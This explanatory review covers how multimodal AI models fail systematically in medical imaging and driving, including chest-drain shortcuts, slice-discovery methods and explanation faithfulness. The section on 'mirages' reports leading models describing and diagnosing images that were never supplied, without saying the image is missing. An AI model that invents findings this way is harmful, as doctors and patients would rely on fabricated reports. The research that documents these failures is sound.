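# Systematic Failures of Multimodal AI Models in Driving and Medical Imaging, and What Explanations Reveal About Them

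## Systematic failures, the models that show them, and what counts as an explanation

Multimodal AI models take in images or other sensor data together with text, and produce an answer, a report or an action. Researchers test them on chest X-rays and other medical scans, and driving companies build them into vehicles. A model has a systematic failure when the same kind of image repeatedly leads to the same kind of error, and a person can describe what those images have in common. Many of these models also provide explanations, such as a picture of the regions that mattered or a paragraph of reasons. How far these explanations help people find out what went wrong depends on how the models are built and on what counts as an explanation.

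### How a vision-language model reads an image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its largest part is usually an ordinary language model, which represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image must be converted into vectors of the same kind before the language model can use it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a common design with a vision encoder, a small "merger" network and a language model.

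*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) gives the numbers for a later Qwen model. The encoder cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a vector. Further layers let each vector take in information from the others. The merger then combines each two-by-two block of vectors into a single visual token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 800 by 800 pixels becomes about 625 tokens. These go into the same sequence as the words of the question, "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it when describing an earlier Qwen model. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token can draw on everything before it.

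Medical models work the same way. MedGemma, an open medical VLM from Google, turns an 896-by-896-pixel image into 256 tokens (*MedGemma vs GPT-4*, 2025), so each token covers a patch 56 pixels wide. CT scans need an extra step because they record a wider range of densities than one grey image can show. MedGemma's developers pick three density ranges, suited to bone and lung, soft tissue, and brain, and load them into the red, green and blue channels of a colour image (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025).

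Small details can be lost when a model converts an image into tokens. In an example from the AllSpark Team, a photograph shows a shoe with four white stripes. The shoe is 63 pixels wide and spans two tokens, and the model counts three stripes. When the researchers enlarge the whole photograph fourfold, which adds no new information, the shoe spans eight tokens and the model counts four stripes.

The design also does not force the answer to depend on the image. The visual tokens are only one part of the sequence, alongside the question and any patient history, and the language model can also draw on what it learned in training.

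### From images to a driving path

A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to produce actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)). The input *x* includes several kinds of data: camera images, sometimes laser measurements, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the car's own speed and steering angle. *F* is a VLM that condenses the input into an internal representation. *H* is an "action head" that converts this representation into an action *a*, typically a list of waypoints (*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂), … that the car should reach at set times in the next few seconds.

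Depending on the design, the head writes the action as text, computes the coordinates directly, scores candidate paths and picks one, or refines random noise step by step into a path. Some systems leave the path to a separate planner and use the VLM only for slower, high-level advice. Many VLAs also produce a written reason for what they do, but with any of these heads, the architecture alone does not guarantee that the path follows from that reason.

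Vehicles also differ in what they measure. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) combines three main sensors. Cameras detect colours and signs. Lidar sends out laser beams and uses their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, which gives exact distances even in the dark. Radar tracks distance and speed in all lighting and weather. Lidar performs worse in bad weather while radar remains reliable, according to *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), so the two sensors complement each other.

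Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors, and *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) sorts fusion methods by when this happens. Early fusion joins the raw data. Mid-level fusion first runs each sensor's data through its own network and then joins the results, which makes it less sensitive to small errors in sensor alignment. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and merges their detections, so it loses any faint clue that appears only when the raw signals are combined.

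Waymo gives a VLM a limited role in its driving system. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, while a VLM uses camera data to interpret rare and puzzling scenes. If a vehicle is burning ahead and the next lane is free, the car has room to drive past, but the VLM can signal that it should turn around. Both components feed a decoder that generates the path, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it splits the work because VLMs on their own are too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing single networks that go from raw sensor data to steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*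 (2026).

This affects how much one can conclude from driving tests. A researcher may show a VLM one camera image and ask whether the car should stop. A wrong answer is much stronger evidence about that VLM than about a vehicle that also has lidar, radar and an independent check on its path.

### Systematic failure and scattered error

*Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines a systematic failure precisely. A domain expert lists concepts that an image may contain, such as a cyclist ahead, a barrier nearby or fog. Let *C* be a set of these concepts that can physically occur together, and let *f*(*C*) be the probability that the model answers wrongly on an image picked at random from all images that contain everything in *C*. The set *C* is a failure mode if *f*(*C*) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that the tester chooses. Testers estimate *f*(*C*)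 from a sample because they can't test every such image.

In a made-up example, two models each misread 50 of 1,000 X-rays, so both score 95%. The first model's errors are scattered across the images. The second makes 45 of its 50 errors on the 60 images that came from one portable scanner. Its error rate *f*(*C*) is 75% on those images and about 0.5% on the other 940. Only the second model has a fault that a hospital could act on, by fixing it or by not using the model on that scanner's images.

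Under this definition, nearly any *C* will pass the threshold if a model is wrong most of the time on everything, so it makes sense to compare *f*(*C*) with the model's overall error rate. A high *f*(*C*) also shows where a model fails, but not why. Fog, for example, may itself confuse the model, or it may tend to occur with something else that does.

A slice is the set of images in an actual dataset that share a meaningful property. For example, X-rays without a chest drain form one slice, and night scenes with a parked bus form another. Testers find systematic failures by measuring accuracy on each slice, which they can do only if the dataset records the property or someone labels the images for it.

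Many bad slices result from a shortcut, in which the model relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in the data but isn't the evidence the task calls for. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder, more realistic conditions. A chest drain is one such cue, because doctors insert it to treat a collapsed lung and its presence therefore predicts the diagnosis. Relying on the cue raises the score as long as cue and diagnosis occur together. The model fails in the slice where one appears without the other, and if the test data contain few such cases, the failures will barely affect the score.

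A VLM may be able to guess an answer from the wording of the question or from background knowledge, a shortcut that doesn't require the image. Visual grounding means that an answer depends on what the image shows. (The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* also uses the phrase more narrowly, for locating a named object in a picture.) A correct answer does not establish grounding. A better check is a counterfactual input, a copy of the original with one relevant thing changed. If someone edits the traffic light from green to red and the answer stays the same, the answer did not depend on the light.

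### What an average score leaves out

Asking a model several versions of the same easy question shows how much a single accuracy figure leaves out, even without slices. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Google, tested 18 recent models this way. Its benchmark has 544 short tasks, more than half of them with an image. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 families of four, and those in a family require the same skill but differ in names, order or layout.

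Each model answered every task six times. The strict score for a family of four tasks is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six for each task, 16 in all, are correct. If a model got *c* of its six answers to a task right, the chance that all four drawn answers are correct is the number of ways to choose four from *c*, divided by the 15 ways to choose four from six. The family's score is the product of these chances over its four tasks. One wrong answer in six lowers a task's chance from 1 to 5/15, or a third.

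The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on the strict score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They solved at least some problems in every family, so a complete lack of the skill does not explain the gap.

The size of the drop helps show whether errors are random or concentrated on particular tasks. If a model that is right 97% of the time made mistakes independently on each try, it would get 16 answers in a row right with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The top models did far better, so their errors must be concentrated on particular tasks. For the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, trying again made little difference. It solved 97.9% of tasks at least once in four tries and 97.5% all four times. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to tasks that a model failed on all six tries, and half to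 tasks that it sometimes got right.

Errors that repeat on one task are still not systematic failures in the sense defined above, because nobody has named the condition under which they occur. The task families show how hard naming that condition can be. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family, it usually had trouble with exactly one task and solved the other three every time. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 for the other three variants combined. Something about that image causes models from different companies to fail, and "spatial reasoning" is too broad a description of it.

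An AI judge attributed 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers to errors of visual perception, chiefly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounts (23%). A second judge from another company arrived at 72%. More reasoning helped little on vision tasks. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 points on vision tasks. People showed the opposite pattern and were most accurate on the visual tasks in a larger pool of candidate tasks.

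The researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed during development, so these figures do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The tasks are also everyday puzzles, which differ greatly from diagnosis or driving. Two findings still apply to those fields. A model can score 97% and still fail on certain images nearly every time, and the weak point tends to be perception, which both radiology and driving depend on.

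### Three kinds of explanation

A heat map, or saliency map, marks the regions of an image that are supposed to have influenced the output, often in red and yellow laid over the original. Radiology software can show one next to its diagnosis. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that a model produces before its answer or action and that is supposed to explain it. Both are meant for the model's user.

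Analysis of internals is mainly a tool for researchers, who examine the numbers inside a network as it runs. One simple method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from those numbers. The AllSpark Team placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip of an image covering ten visual tokens. A probe on the tokens recovered the right count every time. The language model that received the same tokens did well when there were fewer shapes than tokens, but got every answer wrong when there were more. The encoder had therefore preserved the count, and the failure occurred later in the system. Neither the wrong answers nor a heat map could have established this. However, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

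*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince the reader, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the output. Much later work relies on this distinction. An explanation can be one without being the other. For example, a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote could produce sensible reasons that have no connection to how the system reached its decision.

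Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who is given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasons. A doctor who is shown a heat map with a model's prediction could similarly be misled.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test whether it is faithful. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful, as an example invented by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A program highlights words in a text as the supposed basis for its answer, but the highlights are false by design. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results improve.

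Tests of faithfulness therefore have to involve the model. For a heat map, a tester can erase the regions marked as most important and see whether the output changes, then erase the least important ones and see whether it stays the same. This assumes that the parts of an image contribute separately, which is doubtful for a network that mixes information between all of them. Other tests rest on other assumptions, and their results can differ from one task or model to the next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, and proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

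An explanation can also be faithful when the model's reasoning is unsound. If a model diagnoses a collapsed lung from the chest drain, a heat map that highlights the drain may be entirely faithful, and it shows the radiologist that the diagnosis rests on the wrong evidence. A map that highlighted the lung instead would look better but hide the fault.

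## Pneumothorax detectors that relied on chest drains

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Untreated, it can kill within hours. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so a program that detects the condition is most useful for patients who don't have a drain yet.

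*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a pneumothorax detector that did much worse on patients without a chest drain. The detector was an ordinary image classifier, not a VLM, trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 people. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The dataset did not record drains, so the radiologist labelled them in the test set.

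In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain. The detector's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector's positive results were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% of the time when there wasn't. Part of this difference would probably appear with any detector, because positive results are more often correct in a group where the condition is common.

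An invented example shows how much a detector's overall sensitivity depends on the mix of patients. Suppose a test set has 1,000 collapsed lungs, 800 with a drain and 200 without, and a detector finds 95% of those with a drain and 55% of those without. It finds 760 + 110 = 870 of them, so its overall sensitivity is 87%. In an emergency department that uses it on untreated patients, its sensitivity will be only 55%. If the test set had contained 200 cases with a drain and 800 without, the detector's overall sensitivity would have been 63%.

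Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a single label such as "pneumothorax" covers several distinct groups of patients and nobody has recorded which group each patient belongs to. It also affected a hip fracture detector, which found 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. In a collection of bone X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a classifier reached an AUC of 0.98 on images with metal implants and 0.76 on worn joints. The original labels marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal, so poor labels alone may explain the lower AUC, without any shortcut.

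The same doubt applies to the drains, because the researchers expected the labels to be more accurate for X-rays with a drain. That could produce a performance gap even if the detector ignored the tube. A further experiment makes this explanation less likely. The researchers grouped the pneumothorax cases by the detector's internal features and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so the features associated with fewer errors were also associated with drains. A direct test would use a counterfactual input, erasing the drain from the image to see whether the detector's score falls.

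### How Domino searches for slices

The radiologist noticed the drain problem, but another reviewer might not have. Experts can instead list the relevant subgroups in advance and label the test data accordingly, but this is slow and misses any subgroup that nobody thought of. Developers also use heat maps to look for shortcuts, but *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this practice as time-consuming and prone to confirmation bias. The paper's program, Domino, automates the search. It needs the images, the correct labels and the classifier's predictions, but no access to the classifier's internals.

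Domino first turns each image into an embedding, a vector that represents its content. It uses two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on matched pairs such as an X-ray and its report. Training pulls the two vectors of a matched pair together and pushes mismatched ones apart, so an X-ray with a drain should end up near sentences that mention drains.

Domino then sorts the images into clusters with a mixture model, a statistical model in which each cluster has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. It chooses the clusters that maximise

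ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

Here *z*ᵢ is the embedding of image *i*, *y*ᵢ is its true label, *ŷ*ᵢ is the classifier's prediction, and *S*ⱼ means that the image belongs to cluster *j*. P(*S*ⱼ) is the share of images in that cluster. P(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) is large when the image lies near the cluster's centre, and the two terms in square brackets are large when the image's label and prediction are common in the cluster.

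The exponent γ sets how much errors count compared with appearance. If γ is 0, the bracket equals 1 and only the similarity of the images matters. A large γ favors clusters of images with the same label and the same prediction, such as missed pneumothoraces, even if they look less alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. They advise lowering it when the slices make no sense to a person and raising it when the classifier performs well on them. Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those whose predictions differ most from the true labels.

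The last step describes each slice in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average for the most common class in it, since otherwise the best description of a group of pneumothoraces would be "pneumothorax". It then returns the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains. For chest X-rays, it chose among 159,830 pieces of text from doctors' reports.

To test Domino on classifiers with known faults, the researchers built 1,235 settings: 984 with photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. In each, they arranged the training data so that a classifier did at least 10 percentage points worse on a chosen slice. They made the slice rare, gave it wrong labels, or tied the diagnosis to some other feature, as with the drains. Domino recovered the true slice in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers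 scored its descriptions only on photographs, where the correct name or a synonym ranked first in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

Domino failed to recover the slice in nearly two thirds of the settings. Because every setting contained a slice, the test can't measure how often Domino would report a fault in a classifier that has none.

A much simpler method did better than Domino's mixture model on photographs with a slice of the chest-drain type. It groups images by true label and prediction, and treats each group as a slice. In the invented example above, 90 of the 130 missed cases have no drain, compared with 200 of the 1,000 cases overall. When a shortcut is this strong, someone who looks through the missed cases has a good chance of spotting it, as the radiologist did.

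### LADDER and the use of a language model

Domino can only pick a phrase from a list. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, have a large language model read several clues together and propose what went wrong. For pneumothorax, their method works as follows:

1. LADDER divides the X-rays that show a pneumothorax into those the classifier got right and those it missed. It translates the classifier's internal features into a joint image-and-text space, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. The difference represents whatever the correctly classified images have and the missed ones lack.
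2. It retrieves the 100 sentences from radiology reports that lie closest to this difference. Several of the retrieved sentences mention chest tubes, another name for drains.
3. The language model, GPT-4o, receives the sentences but no images. It proposes attributes on which the classifier may depend, and writes five test sentences for each.
4. LADDER scores every image by its similarity to the test sentences. Images with a low score form the slice that supposedly lacks the attribute, and LADDER reports the slice if its error rate is at least 10 points above that of the whole class.

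LADDER identified chest drains as such an attribute. The classifier found about 98% of the pneumothoraces that LADDER scored as having a drain and 31% of the others. These figures probably overstate the drain's effect, because the score comes from the classifier's own features. LADDER also looked for attributes along the direction in which those features differ between the pneumothoraces the classifier found and those it missed, so the method itself produces part of the gap. When Ghosh and colleagues used separate annotations of the drains, the standard classifier's accuracy on pneumothoraces without one was 60.3%.

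To repair the classifier, LADDER also retrains its final layer for each proposed attribute, using data balanced between images with and without that attribute. This raised accuracy on pneumothoraces without a drain from 60.3% to 76.2%, while the best competing method in the main comparison reached 71.3%. On one set of mammograms, accuracy on abnormal cases without calcifications (small deposits of calcium) rose from 45.6% to 82.5%, and on another, accuracy on cancers without them rose from 69.8% to 76.4%. Such an improvement is better evidence of a shortcut than a gap in accuracy between slices, because the researchers changed how often the attribute and the diagnosis occurred together, and the errors fell.

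Some faults can't be found from radiology reports, so Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model the patient records and technical file headers of the mammograms. It proposed age as a factor, and accuracy did differ by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. It also proposed a setting for how the file encodes light and dark, which was associated with a 10-point gap and which a radiologist would be unlikely to suspect from looking at the images.

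### Why a convincing slice can be wrong

A slice that makes sense to a doctor is still only a correlation, and its name may suggest the wrong cause. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extended Domino to use report text and patient records alongside the images, and tested it on chest X-ray classifiers that had deliberately been made faulty. For one classifier, the researchers flipped 30% of the positive labels on frontal X-rays. The word "portable" consistently stood out in the failing slice. Portable machines take frontal X-rays, so the word was correlated with the fault, but a hospital that took it literally would have inspected its portable machines when the fault was in the labels.

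In their pneumothorax test, Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on data that linked medical devices to healthy lungs. The method reliably produced correct words such as "tube" and "line", but the slice still included many images from outside the group with the planted fault. Even with the best combination of data, only 64% of the ten highest-ranked images in the slice belonged to that group, compared with 57% using images alone and 47% among all misclassified images.

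Slice discovery also depends on what the embedding captures. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied their clustering to the bone X-rays, images with metal implants made up 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, so the method missed a subgroup they knew mattered. Liu and colleagues had more success with a classifier that failed on side views. The patient records state the view, and 91% of the top ten images were correct using records alone, compared with 62% using images alone.

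*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such blind spots. Training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the picture, so clusters based on the networks' embeddings could miss failures that this variation causes.

However, networks can retain information about an image's origin. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) trained paired image and text networks on PadChest, a Spanish collection, and tested them on OpenI, another public collection. A simple classifier could still recover from the embeddings which part of the collection an image came from. The labels were folder names, not confirmed hospitals, so the result does not prove that the networks recognise hospitals. But a model could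 use any retained information about origin as a shortcut, and a slice-discovery method could in principle detect it.

Bouaziz and colleagues also asked the networks to pick out the exact report belonging to an X-ray. Among 6,800 OpenI entries, the right one was in the top ten about 0.2% of the time, against 0.15% by chance. The rate was also low on PadChest itself, at about 0.25% against 0.07% by chance, so the move to a new dataset alone does not explain the poor result. Many reports are near duplicates, so some matches counted as wrong were medically acceptable. In a separate test, image classifiers trained on ChestX-ray14 and applied to CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.88. Networks first trained on chest X-rays had higher AUCs than those first trained on everyday photographs, but the researchers no longer had the records of individual runs and do not claim that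 the difference is statistically significant.

The embedding usually comes from a second model with faults of its own. *CB-SLICE* (2026) avoids this by working with classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" in a photograph of a mole, and then base the diagnosis on them. The method can then trace an error to a concept the classifier used, but it doesn't apply to ordinary classifiers, which don't predict concepts first.

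Searching many slices also turns up some that look like systematic failures by chance. If a classifier erred at random on 10% of images, a random slice of 20 images would have about a 4% chance of containing five or more errors. Among 100 such slices, about four would show an error rate of 25% or more, although the classifier has no systematic failure. Domino makes this problem worse by using the errors to form its clusters. The remedy is to write down the slice's description, collect new images that fit it, and measure the error rate again, correcting for the number of slices tested.

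According to *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), most earlier studies in which people described the slices never verified that the model did worse on the group described. Some counted a description as a success if it fitted most of the images in the slice, which measures only whether the slice is coherent. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for systems that locate objects in images, does test for worse performance. It uses a language model to propose conditions for failure, then tests each one statistically against the errors. In driving, researchers can also search for failures by generating new scenes in a simulator, which is harder to do with patients.

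### A whole diagnosis missed

The slice on which a model fails can be an entire disease. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five small open VLMs 6,048 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from ChestX-ray14. The questions covered seven conditions, and half the X-rays used for each condition showed it. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none of the 432 pneumothoraces. On the same images, MedGemma found 38% and Lingshu 67%. Rewording the question did not help Qwen2.5-VL, and a version ten times larger found only 19.

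The two failing models averaged 53% and 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so their averages already suggested a problem. The average was more misleading for MedGemma, the most accurate model at 70%. MedGemma found 95% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, but it also reported atelectasis in 68% of the X-rays that didn't show it.

Drains complicate this test too, because some ChestX-ray14 images were taken after doctors had drained the pneumothorax. Kale and Bajwa therefore repeated the test on a dataset in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL again found none of the 432, including the 144 largest, while Lingshu found 86%. Drains can also mislead researchers who study a model's internals. A probe trained to detect pneumothorax from Lingshu's activations had an AUC of 0.79 on ChestX-ray14, but 0.60 when the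 positive cases were limited to 92 without a visible drain. The probe had apparently learned to rely on drains, as the 2019 detector had.

### Failures by patient group

Hospitals routinely record age and sex, so patient groups defined by them are among the easiest to test. These groups may not be the most important ones, because clinically relevant failures do not always follow the categories that developers have on file, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out. But a model that misses disease more often in one group still harms those patients. According to the review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, earlier work found that chest X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in women, Black patients and people with poor access to care.

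Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, looked for the same pattern in CheXzero. Unlike the VLMs above, which write answers, CheXzero compares an X-ray with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and picks the better match. On 666 X-rays that three radiologists had also read, CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists on three conditions, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. On a much larger set of X-rays from Boston, it wrongly classified women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than other patients. Among women, this rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

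The groups that CheXzero more often wrongly declared healthy were also less often wrongly declared ill. A single cut-off for all patients would produce this pattern if the model gave younger patients lower disease scores than older patients in the same condition, which may happen because younger patients are healthier on average. In that case, the model may distinguish sick from healthy patients equally well in both age groups, and a separate cut-off for each could reduce the gap in error rates. If the model instead reads some patients' X-rays less accurately, it needs a different fix.

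Some of the largest gaps are based on few patients. In the Spanish PadChest data, Yang and colleagues compared men and women on 48 findings, and the rate of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of them. The largest gap, 24 points, was for multiple nodules, with 102 images in total. The gap between the young and the very old reached 100 points for breathing tubes in the neck, with 163 images across all ages. A gap that large suggests that one of the groups had only a handful of cases.

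CheXzero's embeddings also contain information about the patients. A probe could use them to predict whether a patient was Black with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists judged race barely better than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information may cause the missed diagnoses, though a probe cannot show that CheXzero uses it.

Kale and Bajwa found no difference by sex or age in their five models. They gave every group the same number of X-rays with and without each condition, and corrected for the number of comparisons. In ordinary hospital data, some diseases are more common in some groups, so a model that is bad at detecting one disease will look biased against the people who have it most. That could account for some of the gaps in other studies. But those studies also tested different models, and three of Kale and Bajwa's five hardly ever detected several of the conditions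 in anyone, so their detection rates for those conditions could not differ much between groups.

Changing only the patient's stated race or sex is a cleaner way to isolate its effect. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. With a basic prompt, ten differences in accuracy between groups were statistically significant. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, none were, although overall accuracy did not change significantly. Since each case stayed the same, differences in disease between the groups cannot explain the ten significant differences. However, the test only measures how a model responds to a stated race or sex. A model that infers these from the X-ray itself could still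 treat patients differently when the text mentions neither.

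## Medical image questions answered without the image

A medical VLM usually receives an image and a question, often with a patient history, and sometimes the text alone reveals the answer. Researchers check for this, in medicine as in driving, by removing the image and asking the same question again. A high score without images shows that a model can do well on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, using only the text, but the model may still use images when it has them. To find out whether it ignores them, a tester has to leave an image in place and change what it shows.

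### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models often describe a missing image instead of saying that it is missing. The researchers call such a description a mirage. It differs from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an image it did receive.

The researchers' test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories. One asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". They sent only the text, then used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

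GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, had average mirage rates above 60%. Without an image, GPT-5 wrote a full report describing a normal chest X-ray. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a large stroke in the left half of the brain and, in another response, claimed to read a Texas number plate. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each giving microscopic detail that fit its answer.

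The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. Evaluators often tell models to base their statements on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. With that instruction and no image, most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. In the companies' own chat apps, models more often pointed out that the image was missing, but the attachment line removed this advantage. Hospital software may add such a line automatically, so if an upload fails, the doctor could receive a normal-looking report that isn't based on any image.

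To see what kind of findings a model invents, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing the images, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and responses with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The test covers only one model, and the prompt stated that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis. A guess from the text alone would also lean towards disease, because people who ask for a diagnosis of a mole are often worried about it.

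### How much of a score remains without images

Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. A model that gets 60% of questions right without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 75%. They tested four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. The models' average mirage scores were 70% to 80%. Averages by benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

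Lucky guesses raise these figures. In this test, the medical benchmark VQA-RAD consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing gets about half of them right. A model with 80% accuracy on it would have a mirage score of about 63% even if the text contained no clues.

The study also gives how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks. The table below converts these counts into percentages. MicroVQA has microscopy questions, MedXpertQA-MM has expert medical questions, and MMMU-Pro has questions from 30 academic subjects.

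| Benchmark | Model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
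| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |

Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the extra accuracy that images provided. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on the two medical benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it answered 32.1% of questions correctly without images, and images added 36.7 points. On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro without images and more accurate with them. This could mean the newer model relies less on text, or that it more often declined to answer when the image was missing.

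The scores are still well above chance, which is 20% for the five-option questions of MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Part of the gap comes from ordinary medical knowledge, since a patient's age and symptoms narrow down the diagnosis. Part probably comes from training on public copies of the benchmarks. When the prompt named the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on both medical benchmarks. MMMU-Pro's creators had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, but models still answered almost half of the remaining questions correctly without images.

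Older models also depended on text. Across 1,014 medical cases, the accuracy of GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama-3.2-90B and LLaVA-Med rose steadily with the amount of informative text, while people's accuracy at interpreting the same kind of images did not.

The most extreme result in the Stanford study came from a text-only model. The researchers trained a small Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out ReXVQA questions, it outperformed every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled the reference ones and included visual findings.

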